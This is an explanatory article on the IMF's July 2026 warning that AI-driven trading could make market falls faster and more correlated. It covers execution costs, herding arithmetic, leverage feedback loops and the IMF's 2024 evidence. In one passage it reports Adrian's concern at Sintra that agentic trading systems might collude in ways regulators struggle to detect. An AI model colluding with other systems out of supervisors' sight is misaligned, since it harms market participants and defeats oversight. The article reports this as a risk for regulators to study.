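# The IMF's July 2026 warning that AI could amplify market volatility and systemic risk

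## What the IMF said in July 2026

On 23 July 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, a blog post by Tobias Adrian, who then ran the IMF department that monitors banks and capital markets. Adrian (2026) argued that AI makes trading and lending work better in ordinary times, but that its speed could make a crisis faster, more correlated and harder to manage. He wrote for central banks and financial supervisors, and much of the post sets out what they should do.

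### The terms of the argument

Volatility is how widely a price moves over a given period. Analysts usually measure it as the standard deviation of returns, which is roughly how far a typical day's percentage gain or loss is from the average. If one day's move does not predict the next, volatility grows with the square root of the number of trading days. A share with a daily standard deviation of 1 percent therefore has an annual volatility of about 16 percent, because a year has about 252 trading days.

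Large price moves do most harm where liquidity is low and leverage is high. Liquidity is how easily investors can trade large amounts of an asset without moving its price much, and leverage is the use of borrowed money to invest. A fund might hold $100 of shares, bought with $20 of its own money and $80 of borrowed money. If the shares fall 5 percent, the fund loses a quarter of its own money, and its lenders may demand cash that it can raise only by selling. When many funds sell into a market with few buyers, prices fall further and more funds have to sell. Systemic risk is the risk that such trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide payments, credit or markets, so a volatile week for share prices is not systemic if banks and payment systems keep working.

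Central banks issue a country's money, set its short-term interest rates and lend to banks that run short of cash in a panic. Financial supervisors check that individual banks, insurers, funds and exchanges follow the rules, including those on how much capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) a bank must hold. Some institutions do both. The European Central Bank (ECB), for example, sets interest rates for the euro area and supervises its largest banks.

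"AI" covers several kinds of program, which pose different problems in a crisis. A rule-based trading algorithm follows instructions written by a person, such as selling a holding once its price drops 5 percent. A machine-learning program derives its own rule from past data, so its developers can be less sure how it will behave in conditions the data didn't include. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on huge amounts of text. It can summarise a company's earnings call within seconds, and a trading firm can turn the summary into a signal to buy or sell. An AI agent carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as researching a trade, placing the order and adjusting it, without a person approving each step.

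In the July post, Adrian discusses machine learning and generative AI (models that produce text, code or images), but he never uses the word "agent". He had discussed agents three weeks earlier in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), a speech at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. He warned there that fully "agentic" trading systems might promote collusion as they interact, and that regulators might struggle to detect it.

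### The argument in order

Adrian opens with three priorities for the authorities. They should strengthen oversight of AI in trading, in lending and in their own supervisory tools. They should find out who uses AI, what it depends on, and where synchronised trading strategies could make the prices of different assets move together. And they should cooperate across borders on cyber defence and on operational resilience, the ability to keep services running through a failure or an attack. These steps are needed, he argues, because shocks spread differently and can become systemic sooner as trading, credit decisions and supervision move into real time.

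Adrian starts with markets, where machine-learning models already generate high-frequency trading signals and generative AI processes earnings calls, regulatory filings and economic news as they appear. In the full text, republished by the New Zealand site interest.co.nz as *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, he calls the effect so far "evolutionary rather than disruptive" but adds that AI integration is accelerating among large investment banks, asset managers and hedge funds.

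He considers the effects largely positive under normal conditions. AI-driven order execution can improve liquidity, lower trading costs and speed up price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect new information. In consumer and small-business lending, AI-supported models strengthen fraud detection and let lenders use a wider range of data to assess borrowers.

Adrian argues that those same features can amplify a fall in prices when markets are under stress. Some AI-based funds rebalance (trade to return a portfolio to the holdings its strategy calls for) much faster than traditional funds do, and when many models respond to similar signals, their trades push prices in the same direction. He grants that herding, in which many investors make the same trade at about the same time, is not new, but he thinks AI can change how it unfolds. He suggests that future flash crashes, which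 are very fast, deep falls in prices that largely reverse within minutes or hours, may come less from coding errors than from "many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information". On this account, the market could drop even if each model did what its owner intended, because the models are alike.

AI-based strategies can also be opaque, which makes the danger harder to see. After a turbulent day, even a sophisticated firm may struggle to explain why its strategy traded as it did, so a supervisor who asks may learn little. Adrian wants supervisors to watch such strategies more closely, map the correlations between them, and run stress tests (estimates of how firms or markets would fare in a severe but plausible scenario) that account for the speed and interaction of AI decisions. These measures would supplement ordinary capital and liquidity buffers, which he expects to remain central.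 He also thinks that, over time, well-governed AI could offset human biases and make decisions across the market more diverse.

Adrian also writes in the post that banks may use AI to do in real time back-office and risk work that once took days. Exchanges, payment systems and clearinghouses, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers, may use it to spot anomalies. Many of these applications rely on a small number of cloud, data or model suppliers. Individual firms may not notice this shared dependence, but a technical fault, cyberattack or geopolitical dispute affecting one supplier could hit many institutions at once. Adrian adds that regulators can worsen the problem if their rules implicitly favour a few approved suppliers or push firms towards similar tools.

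Supervisors also use AI, under the label SupTech. Authorities in France, Portugal, Germany and Japan apply machine learning to data on securities and derivatives, while the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the Bank of Canada use language-processing software to analyze supervisory reports and consumer complaints. Adrian expects AI to make supervision faster and broader, but he also sees a risk of blind spots if officials rely too heavily on automated output, especially when the systems perform poorly under stress. He cites with approval the principle that AI should augment supervisory judgment, not replace it.

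The last topic is cyberattacks. Generative AI makes phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access) more convincing and lets attackers exploit software flaws sooner after they are discovered. Defenders have the same tools, and Adrian cites a survey by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, in which most central banks were adopting or planning to adopt generative AI to detect and respond to threats.

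He concludes that AI can reinforce financial resilience around the world if policymakers act early and collectively. Without such action, he warns, future bouts of instability may be "faster, more correlated, and harder to manage" than earlier ones.

### How strong the claim is

In the post, Adrian describes a way AI could make a crisis worse and asks the authorities to prepare for it. He does not give a probability, a date or an estimate of losses, and he names no crash that AI has caused. He mostly hedges his statements about markets under stress: AI "can" make markets more tightly coupled, flash crashes "may" arise from parallel reactions, and an outage "could" affect many institutions.

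He is firmer on cyberattacks, stating as fact that generative AI is making them faster and more sophisticated. He is also firmer on funds that rebalance quickly, writing that "IMF analysis shows" they do so "amplifying swings". A researcher can count how often a fund trades from its own records, but needs further evidence to infer that the trading amplifies swings across a whole market.

Pinol (2026) reported in *MNI INTERVIEW* that on 1 July Adrian cautioned policymakers against basing AI rules only on downside scenarios and stifling productivity gains as a result.

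### Who was speaking

The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble. It also carries out surveillance, in which its staff regularly review each member's economy and policies, examine national financial sectors in depth, and publish analysis of risks that cross borders. It does not regulate banks or exchanges. Adrian describes its role on AI as helping countries identify weak points, share experience and develop policy.

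Adrian was the IMF's Financial Counsellor and Director of its Monetary and Capital Markets Department, responsible for its work on financial surveillance, financial regulation and capital markets, according to his official IMF profile, *Tobias Adrian* (2025). He had previously been a senior vice president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Central Banking's *People moves* noted that he had run the IMF department since 2017. Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters on 8 June that he would step down on 31 August, so the July post appeared in his last six weeks as director. By late November, when Jeffery (2026) interviewed him for *The IMF's Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*, he was an IMF adviser.

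"The IMF warns" is shorthand for a warning by the IMF's most senior official on financial markets. His rank did not make the post IMF policy. The IMF describes its blog as a forum for the views of staff and officials, which "do not necessarily represent the views of the IMF and its Executive Board". IMF Notes, a series of short analytical papers that includes *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi 2026), carry a similar disclaimer. More research and review go into the *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF's twice-yearly survey of financial risks. Teams of staff assemble the data and explain their methods, and the Executive Board discusses the report before publication, although the conclusions remain those of the staff. Official positions come from the Board, whose directors represent the member countries.

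The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, has since taken up part of the argument. At a conference that the IMF held with China's central bank on 3 December 2026, she listed possible herding by AI agents among the new vulnerabilities in markets, as Du Chuan (杜川, 2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai. A separate IMF warning is easy to confuse with Adrian's. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, introduced the October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* and named an "artificial intelligence-driven market correction" as one of its three key risks. They meant a fall in the prices of AI-related assets if investment and profits in that industry falter. Adrian's July post is about financial firms' use of AI, and its argument doesn't depend on a fall in AI companies' shares.

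### The research behind the post

Adrian cites no study in the sentence on fast-rebalancing funds, but it matches *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*, chapter 3 of the IMF's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*. The chapter compares exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are investment funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange, and finds much higher turnover in those that AI steers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, the accompanying blog post by Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024), puts that turnover at about once a month.

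More recent IMF work offers no better match for the claim about funds. Adrian's Sintra speech contains no data on them. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note from June, covers cyberattacks and describes "material, nonlinear, and rapidly escalating risks to financial stability". That note may well explain the firmer tone of the post's section on cyber threats. The 2024 chapter remains the most likely basis for the claim about funds, and it was 21 months old when Adrian wrote.

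Nassira Abbas, Dirk Jan Grolleman and Benjamin Mosk led the team that wrote the chapter. Data on how firms use AI were scarce, so the team combined interviews with indirect measures. IMF staff met banks, asset managers, AI vendors, rating agencies, academics and the firms that run market infrastructure, and received detailed responses from 27 stakeholders. They separately consulted 10 capital-market supervisors in advanced and emerging economies. For the indirect measures, they counted patent filings that mention AI alongside algorithmic trading (trading in which a computer program decides or carries out orders), tracked AI skills in LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, and analysed share prices and fund turnover. The 27 stakeholders were well informed because they worked directly with AI, but they were not representative of the average firm, and some had AI products to sell.

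The team reached calmer conclusions than a reader of the July post might expect. They described AI in capital markets as "relatively nascent" and wrote that the risks to financial stability "appear contained". They called most adoption "evolutionary", a word Adrian used again in 2026. Most of the firms they consulted were quite uncomfortable with letting AI trade without human oversight.

The risks listed in the 2024 chapter are nonetheless close to Adrian's: speed and volatility under stress, opacity, reliance on a few suppliers, and cyberattacks together with market manipulation. Under opacity, the chapter included a concern that Adrian did not repeat in July, that AI would move more trading from banks to hedge funds and other firms that face lighter rules. Abbas and colleagues were also more cautious about amplification, taking the increased trading of several AI-driven ETFs during the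 market turmoil of March 2020 as a sign of potential for herd-like selling. Adrian's phrase "amplifying swings" comes close to stating that possibility as a finding.

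## What AI does for trading in normal markets

Adrian starts from the premise that AI makes markets work better on ordinary days, which is why firms keep adopting it. Most of the evidence for that premise comes from algorithmic trading in general, which is much older than large language models, so it is hard to tell how much AI itself has added.

### One trade from start to finish

Suppose an asset manager buys 100,000 shares in a retailer at about $50 each. The firm starts by collecting prices, company accounts and news, along with "alternative" data such as social media posts. A language model can convert text into numbers that the firm's other programs can use, for instance by scoring how confident the retailer's managers sounded on an earnings call. Older programs counted positive and negative words, and they misread phrases such as "not as bad as feared". The IMF's 2024 chapter lists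 sarcasm detection among the ways to get better signals from text. People at the firm still choose which data to buy and check that the firm may lawfully use it.

The firm then turns the data into a signal, a number that forecasts a return. For example, it might forecast that the retailer's shares will beat the market by 0.5 percent over the next month. A traditional model might use five or ten inputs and assume that each has a fixed, separate effect. Machine learning can search hundreds of inputs for those that matter only in combination, such as rising web traffic at a company whose inventory is shrinking.

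The same power makes it easy to find patterns that are pure luck. If researchers test 1,000 worthless signals and accept any result that chance would produce only 5 percent of the time, about 50 will pass. Adrian pointed out at Sintra that generative AI speeds up the coding and back-testing of strategies (running them on past data), and a firm that tests more ideas will also find more flukes. Careful researchers hold back some data for a final test, and a person usually decides whether a signal goes into use. Most firms the IMF consulted in 2024 ruled out any AI-generated strategy that people did not understand.

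Even with a good forecast, the fund still has to decide how much to buy. If it already owns shares in three other retailers, a month of weak consumer spending could hurt all four holdings, so a small purchase may be wiser. Portfolio software weighs the forecast against this kind of risk and the cost of trading, and machine learning can improve its estimates of how holdings move together. The portfolio manager sets the limits and typically approves large changes. The gains at this stage look modest. Chen and Ren (2022), whose study the IMF chapter cites, found that AI-powered mutual funds did not beat the market, although they beat similar funds run by people.

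Once the manager has approved the purchase, a trader gives the order to an execution algorithm, which splits it into small pieces and sends them out over minutes or hours. A simple algorithm follows a timetable, such as buying a tenth of the order every half-hour. A machine-learning version forecasts trading volume and buys more when there are likely to be many sellers. The trader picks the algorithm, the deadline and the highest acceptable price.

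For each piece of an order, the program picks an exchange and either posts a price and waits or pays what sellers are asking. It does this in fractions of a second, and nobody approves the individual orders. People control the program only by setting limits in advance and by switching it off. Corporate bond trading is harder to automate because many bonds rarely trade and have no up-to-date price, but a model can estimate one from related markets.

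Banks and brokers seem to have been slower to use AI in execution than in research. In a survey of their front offices for *Everything, everywhere*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, research ranked first among 15 uses of AI. Best execution, the duty to get clients the best available terms, ranked last.

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, reports that AI is changing the work before, during and after a trade. After the trade, software compares the price paid with the market price when the order began, flags anything unusual and drafts reports for clients and regulators. A risk manager decides whether an alert matters.

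### What a large order costs

Adrian expects three benefits from AI in normal conditions. Two of them, better liquidity and lower transaction costs, are closely linked because a large order costs little in a liquid market.

A share has two prices at any moment. The bid is the most that any buyer is offering, and the ask is the least that any seller will accept. If the bid is $49.99 and the ask is $50.01, the bid-ask spread is 2 cents, and an investor who buys immediately pays 1 cent more than the midpoint of $50. On 100,000 shares, that extra cent comes to $1,000.

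However, the ask applies only to a limited number of shares. Suppose sellers offer 10,000 shares at $50.01, another 10,000 at $50.02, and so on in one-cent steps. To buy 100,000 shares at once, the asset manager has to pay ten different prices, from $50.01 to $50.10. The average is $50.055, which is 5.5 cents above the midpoint, so the trading cost is $5,500. Of that, $4,500 is price impact, the extra the buyer pays because the order pushes the price up.

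Suppose the algorithm buys 10,000 shares at a time and new sellers arrive between slices. There would be no price impact if they brought the ask back to $50.01, but in practice other traders notice steady buying and raise their prices. If each slice leaves the price 0.2 cents higher, the last slice costs 1.8 cents a share more than the first, and the average increase is 0.9 cents. The price impact falls to $900 and the total cost to $1,900.

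An ordinary schedule achieves that saving without AI. Machine learning might increase it by forecasting when sellers will be plentiful. If better timing halved the lasting effect of each slice, the order would cost $1,450.

| How the manager buys 100,000 shares | Half-spread | Price impact | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | $1,000 | $4,500 | $5,500 |
| Ten slices on a fixed timetable | $1,000 | $900 | $1,900 |
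| Ten slices timed with machine learning | $1,000 | $450 | $1,450 |

In this invented example, slicing saves $3,600 and machine learning saves another $450, or about 0.01 percent of the order's value. The extra saving is still worth having for a big firm, because it would come to $900,000 on $10 billion of similar orders.

Slicing also exposes the buyer to unrelated price moves during the wait. With a daily volatility of 1 percent, a $50 share typically moves about 50 cents in a day. If the manager spreads the purchases evenly over the day, the average price could easily be 25 cents above or below the starting price, a difference of $25,000. These gains and losses largely cancel out over hundreds of orders, while the saving on price impact recurs with each one. But a manager who expects good news tomorrow morning will want to buy faster and accept the higher impact.

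AI can also narrow spreads. Market makers continually offer both to buy and to sell, and they earn the spread between the two prices. They lose money when news arrives and a faster trader buys at their old price before they can change it, so they set wider spreads to cover those losses. Better short-term forecasts from AI reduce the losses, and competition should then push market makers to pass some of the gain on to investors. Participants in the IMF's 2024 interviews named narrower spreads among the benefits of AI.

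Research on algorithmic trading broadly supports the view that it improves liquidity. The IMF chapter cites Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) among the studies in which algorithms improved liquidity and made prices more informative, but also increased short-term volatility. It also cites Scholtus, van Dijk and Frijns (2014) and Yadav (2015) on how algorithms can increase volatility after economic news and drive away well-informed investors. If fast programs detect such an investor's buying and raise their prices, the investor earns less from doing research and may do less of it. All three studies predate large language models, so their evidence on fast automated trading applies to today's AI only by extension.

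### Fewer sudden jumps in share prices

For the 2024 chapter, IMF staff tested whether markets had become smoother by looking for jumps in the five-minute price changes of 235 US stocks from 2007 to 2024. They counted a change as a jump if it was too big to be part of the stock's ordinary variation, after adjusting for the time of day. They then separated out the jumps that coincided with a jump in a large ETF tracking the S&P 500 index of big US companies, since those probably reflected news about the whole market. The remaining jumps were specific to one company, and can happen when few traders are ready to take the other side of an order.

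These company-specific jumps became rarer over the period and were more common when the stock's own bid-ask spread was wide. The staff concluded that algorithmic trading may have helped reduce jumps by improving liquidity, and that AI-driven algorithms could take this further.

The data show a long decline in sudden moves among established US stocks, but they can't show that AI caused it, because the test doesn't measure how much AI trading, or even algorithmic trading, took place in each stock. Much else changed between 2007 and 2024, and the period opens with a global financial crisis. Sudden moves could also be causing wider spreads, rather than the reverse, since market makers tend to widen their spreads after such moves. The staff used only stocks with data for the whole period, which leaves out companies that failed during it or listed later.

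Five-minute data can also miss very short crashes, a weakness directly relevant to the July warning. If a share falls 8 percent and recovers within the same five minutes, the measured change is close to zero. The number of recorded jumps could therefore fall even while such crashes became more common.

### Faster reactions to the Federal Reserve

The IMF's evidence on price discovery comes from the minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The minutes are long and complex, and everyone receives them at the same time, so they are a good test of how quickly traders can process text. IMF staff compared the S&P 500's moves in the first 45 seconds after a release with its move after 15 minutes. If the index was up 0.1 percent after 15 seconds and 0.5 percent after 15 minutes, the ratio of the early move to the later one was one-fifth. A negative ratio meant that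 the index had first moved in the opposite direction.

The staff compared releases of the minutes from before and after 2017. In the earlier releases, the index's move after 15 seconds was apparently unrelated to its move after 15 minutes. In the later ones, Abbas and colleagues reported, the 15-second move was more consistently in the same direction as the 15-minute move. No analyst can read the minutes in 15 seconds, so those first trades must come largely from programs or from people reacting to headlines.

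Each group contains only 15 releases, because the staff included a release only if the index had moved by more than 0.2 percent after 15 minutes. With so few cases, two or three unusual days could change the result. The rule also excludes releases after which the index jumped immediately and then returned to where it started. These reversals matter because a market that reacts faster may also overreact more often.

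The dividing line is also a problem because it is the publication of a 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The paper was about machine translation, and OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five years later, so some of the later group may come from years when few traders, if any, used such models on the minutes. Trading firms also gained faster computers and better versions of older text-reading programs over the period, and in 2022 and 2023 investors followed the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation unusually closely.

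A stronger test would compare the minutes with a release that needs almost no reading, such as the monthly inflation figure. If reactions to the minutes had sped up much more than reactions to that figure, language models would be a more likely cause. The existing test suggests that the market became faster at processing a difficult text, but it doesn't show how.

Some investors gain more than others from the extra speed. An investor who buys a minute after the release gets a price that better reflects what the Committee said. But having prices adjust in 15 seconds instead of five minutes is worth a great deal to rival trading firms and very little to a pension fund that will hold the shares for ten years.

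### How widely firms use AI

In 2024 the IMF estimated that algorithms carried out about 70 percent of share trading in the United States and more than half of futures trading. Those figures include simple programs that follow a timetable, so they don't measure the use of AI. ETFs that used AI to choose and adjust their holdings managed less than $1 billion in total, in a US share market worth tens of trillions of dollars.

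How much trading used AI depended heavily on the definition. Trading firms on the Euronext exchange told the AFM in 2023 that they used machine learning, explicitly or implicitly, in 80 to 100 percent of their trading algorithms. In some of those algorithms, machine learning may only have supplied a signal. A survey of Dutch energy traders suggested that the more autonomous algorithms still relied on simpler methods.

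Patent applications and job advertisements, both indirect measures of AI use in trading, show different trends. According to Abbas and colleagues, AI featured in 19 percent of patent applications on algorithmic trading in 2017 and in more than half every year from 2020. However, firms can patent things they never use. The share of US job advertisements for traders, portfolio managers and similar roles that mentioned AI was 4.5 percent in 2019, peaked at 6.6 percent in 2022 and fell to 4.9 percent in 2023.

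The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, provides some of the most detailed recent figures. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86 percent were using AI, compared with 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators cautioned that the mix of firms and the scope of the survey had changed.

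Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80 percent had deployed AI agents. Most used them to support human decisions, and 46 percent had agents that could act within preset rules. Only 2 percent had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9 percent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades or to do other sensitive work, such as making payments.

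The 9 percent is a share of all firms surveyed, including insurers and others for which trading may be a small part of the business, so the share among specialist trading firms could be higher. The survey also counts firms rather than the money they trade, and one large trading firm with an autonomous agent could affect the market more than dozens of small users.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. This probably refers to AI agents choosing what to buy or sell, because a person cannot approve each order in a high-frequency strategy. Adrian said at Sintra that such strategies already make heavy use of machine learning.

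Industry sources give a similar picture. Lyudvig (2026) reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that sets voluntary standards, said the use of more advanced AI in wholesale markets was at a relatively early stage. In *AI in Markets*, Lambert (2026) summarized the board's review as finding that firms had embedded AI in their processes but that it did not yet deal with the market autonomously.

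About a fifth of EU businesses across all industries used some form of AI in 2025, up roughly 6.5 percentage points from 2024, according to the main adoption figure in Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), an ECB special feature of 18 November. US surveys show higher use in finance than in manufacturing. Banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' summary of the feature, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

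The feature also warns against comparing survey results directly, because surveys differ in their definitions, questions and populations. These differences may explain why the UK survey found agents at 80 percent of firms, while a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, cited in a news report carried by Euronext, put agentic AI use at 52 percent.

Everyone the IMF interviewed in 2024 expected people to stay "in the loop" for another three to five years (until 2027 to 2029), especially for large investment decisions. The 2026 surveys are consistent with that forecast so far. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, agreed that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. But in *Agents of change* (2026), she added that this could change quickly and that keeping a person in the loop for every action by an agent was unlikely to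 be realistic. Execution algorithms already have this limit, since a manager can approve the purchase of 100,000 shares but not each of the orders that a program sends in fractions of a second to complete it.

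## How similar models can deepen a market fall

An execution algorithm can buy 100,000 shares cheaply only if enough people are willing to sell to it over the day. The July warning concerns days when many programs place sell orders at once and few investors want to buy. Adrian describes this danger briefly and without numbers, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work and what it depends on.

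### From one shock to a wave of selling

Suppose US inflation turns out much higher than investors expected. Higher inflation usually means higher interest rates, which make shares worth less, so a fall of 2 percent might be a reasonable response. Programs at 100 funds read the figure within a second. Most were trained on the same price history and receive the same news feeds, so they make similar forecasts and send their sell orders together. Market makers buy some of the shares, but they lower their bids as they buy because they don't want to keep adding to a losing position.

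The falling price then gives other investors a reason to sell. Trend-following programs sell because the price is dropping, and risk-control programs sell because volatility has risen. Funds that borrowed money sell because their lenders want cash. None of these sales reflects new information about inflation. They push the price down again, and some market makers then offer to buy fewer shares or switch off their programs. The IMF's 2024 chapter describes a similar sequence, in which models all move into safe assets during a shock and create "a self-fulfilling spiral of fire sales".

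All of this can happen without AI. In 1987 many US funds used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limited clients' losses by selling stock-index futures as the market fell. On 19 October the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 percent. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, attributed the crash to algorithmic trading. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, was more cautious in a later set of teaching slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that portfolio insurance and program trading contributed to the crash.

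Danielsson thinks AI could make selling more uniform. He expects most financial institutions to end up running the same few leading models and buying data from the same few vendors, such as Bloomberg and LSEG. They would then see the same risk at the same time, and when they all sold, nobody would be left to buy. He thinks people are more stabilizing because their judgments differ more. Competition limits this uniformity somewhat, because trading firms keep their strategies secret and make money by finding what their rivals have missed.

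### Why a small correlation matters

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together. It is 0 when they have no linear relationship and 1 when they move in perfect step. Suppose each of N funds places one net order a day, which is as likely to be a purchase as a sale and has a standard deviation of σ dollars. If every pair of funds has the same correlation, ρ, the standard deviation of their combined orders is:

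σ√(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

The formula comes from adding variances, which are squared standard deviations. Each fund contributes σ², for a total of Nσ². Each fund's order also tends to move with those of the other N − 1 funds, which adds N(N − 1)ρσ². The square root of the sum is the formula above. With 100 funds, the first part has 100 terms and the second has 9,900, so even a weak correlation can make the second part larger than the first.

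The table shows the result for 100 funds when each fund's order has a standard deviation of $10 million. The last column assumes that the combined orders follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

| Correlation between funds | Standard deviation of combined orders | Chance of net selling above $500 million on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | About 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.1 | About $330 million | About 1 in 15 |
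| 0.5 | About $711 million | About 1 in 4 |
| 1 | $1 billion | About 1 in 3 |

When the funds' orders are uncorrelated, most of them cancel out because some funds buy while others sell. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in the records of any two funds, but it more than triples the amount that the rest of the market typically has to absorb. Net selling of more than $500 million, which would practically never happen among independent funds, then happens about once every three weeks.

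Adding more funds reduces risk much less when their orders are correlated. If the number of funds doubles to 200, the standard deviation of their combined orders rises by only about 41 percent, to $141 million, when the funds are independent. When their orders have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation nearly doubles, to $647 million. A market with hundreds of AI funds could therefore still be fragile if the funds shared even a little of their reasoning.

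The formula is much simpler than a real market because it assumes that all funds are the same size and that every pair has the same, unchanging correlation. In practice, two funds may look unrelated for years and then sell together because they have the same lender or similar risk limits. Correlations from calm periods can therefore understate the danger. The formula applies equally to buying, so similar models could also produce sudden rallies.

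### How a first fall grows

The second calculation concerns selling that results from the fall itself. Let s be the first fall in percent, and let a be the further fall caused by the selling that each 1 percent fall sets off. If a is 0.5, a 2 percent shock leads to selling that lowers the price by another 1 percent. That leads to a further 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, until the total approaches 4 percent. As long as a is below 1, the total is:

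s + as + a²s + … = s/(1 − a)

If a is 0.8, the same 2 percent shock becomes a fall of 10 percent. If a is 1 or more, the series has no limit, and the price keeps falling until the sellers run out, new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading.

Leverage is one source of this feedback. The leveraged fund described earlier holds $100 of shares, five times its own money of $20. If the shares fall 1 percent, it has $99 of shares and $19 of its own money. To get back to five times, it has to sell $4 of shares, leaving $95. A group of such funds with $10 billion of shares would sell about $400 million for every 1 percent fall.

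The damage from those sales depends on liquidity. If it takes $800 million of selling to move the market 1 percent, then a is 0.5. Suppose market makers reduce their trading until $500 million is enough. The funds behave as before, but a rises to 0.8, and the total fall after a 2 percent shock rises from 4 percent to 10 percent.

These results depend on *a* staying the same from one round to the next. It would probably rise at first, as market makers left, and drop later, as the forced sellers finished and bargain hunters moved in. It is also hard to measure, because prices in a real crash reflect both bad news and forced selling. The calculation leaves out anyone who buys because shares have become cheap.

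The formula leaves out time, but the speed of selling also affects how far prices fall. Suppose a is 0.8 and large pension funds need two days to decide to buy, after which they absorb all further selling. If each round of selling takes a day, only two rounds follow the first shock before the pension funds step in, and the fall stops at about 4.9 percent. If each round takes a minute, almost the entire 10 percent fall happens before they decide to buy. Prices may well recover once they do, but by then some leveraged funds will have sold at the bottom or failed.

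Speed also gives each seller a reason to sell first. Danielsson illustrates this with the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had borrowed heavily from several banks. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank acted early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. A bank that expects its rivals' programs to sell within seconds has much less reason to wait.

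### When the buyers step back

According to the IMF's 2024 chapter, liquidity might disappear partly because firms often program their trading algorithms to reduce risk or shut down when volatility is high, particularly when prices behave in ways that are new to the algorithm. In a Dutch survey of energy traders that the chapter cites, 14 of 15 reported limits on the positions their algorithms could hold, 13 had price limits and 12 had volume limits. Each limit protects the firm that sets it, but if many firms set similar ones, a large price move can trigger them together, and the market loses its buyers just as selling increases.

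People the IMF interviewed said that AI-driven algorithms are subject to the same limits. In a crisis unlike anything in their data, such as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, AI models might also shut down. People would then have to take over a huge number of trades in the middle of the crisis.

IMF staff looked for signs of this withdrawal in US share-trading data. They compared the ratios of cancelled orders and hidden orders to completed trades at different levels of implied volatility, which is investors' expected volatility as inferred from option prices. As implied volatility rose, the cancelled-order ratio fell sharply and the hidden-order ratio increased.

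High-frequency traders constantly cancel orders on ordinary days as they update their prices, so the fall in cancellations may mean that these traders have become less active. Big investors often use hidden orders, whose size other traders cannot see, to limit their price impact when liquidity is poor. The staff called both patterns consistent with liquidity that becomes "flighty" under stress.

But the cancellation figures have another possible explanation. Suppose a market maker posts 100 orders on a calm day, cancels 95 and completes five trades, a ratio of 19 cancellations per trade. On a volatile day, prices might move so fast that other traders fill ten of its 100 orders before it can cancel them. The ratio drops to nine, even though the firm has posted just as many orders. A direct measure of the shares on offer near the current price would be better evidence of withdrawal. The data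 also don't separate AI-driven algorithms from other kinds.

The chapter cites similar evidence from the US Treasury bond market, where digital trading improved liquidity overall but may have led to rare and extreme shortages of it under stress (Bouveret and colleagues, 2015). In such a market, average trading costs can fall for years even as conditions on the worst days deteriorate. The chapter also cites a 2017 paper by Adrian, Fleming and Vogt, which found that the presence of high-frequency traders affects market liquidity.

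### Do AI funds really trade faster?

Adrian's sentence about fast-rebalancing funds rests on the 2024 comparison of turnover, the share of its holdings that a fund replaces over a period. AI-driven ETFs turn over their holdings about once a month, or roughly 1,200 percent a year. Abbas and colleagues put the figure well under 100 percent for ordinary share ETFs run by active managers. Turnover had been increasing at the AI funds, while at other ETFs it was stable or slightly declining.

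Some AI-based funds trade much more than traditional ones, but higher turnover doesn't mean that they react faster. A fund could replace all its shares on the first day of each month and make no trades for the rest of it. Even a fund that trades a little every day could take hours to respond to bad news, and a flash crash may be over in minutes.

The evidence on how AI-driven funds behave under stress is weaker. IMF staff plotted the monthly turnover of three AI-driven ETFs against the VIX, an index of expected US share-price volatility, and found that all three traded more during the turmoil of March 2020. They called this some evidence of procyclicality, the tendency to strengthen whatever the market is already doing. But turnover includes purchases as well as sales, so the increase could also have come from funds buying shares that others were selling. Many investors changed their portfolios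 that month, but the staff did not plot ordinary ETFs for comparison.

The AI-driven ETFs were also tiny, with less than $1 billion between them. If they replaced their holdings once a month, they would sell about $50 million of shares on an average trading day. Investors in the US market trade hundreds of billions of dollars of shares a day, so these sales could not have moved it much. The ETFs' trading is useful mainly as a hint of what larger AI investors might do, though hedge funds and trading firms may use quite different strategies.

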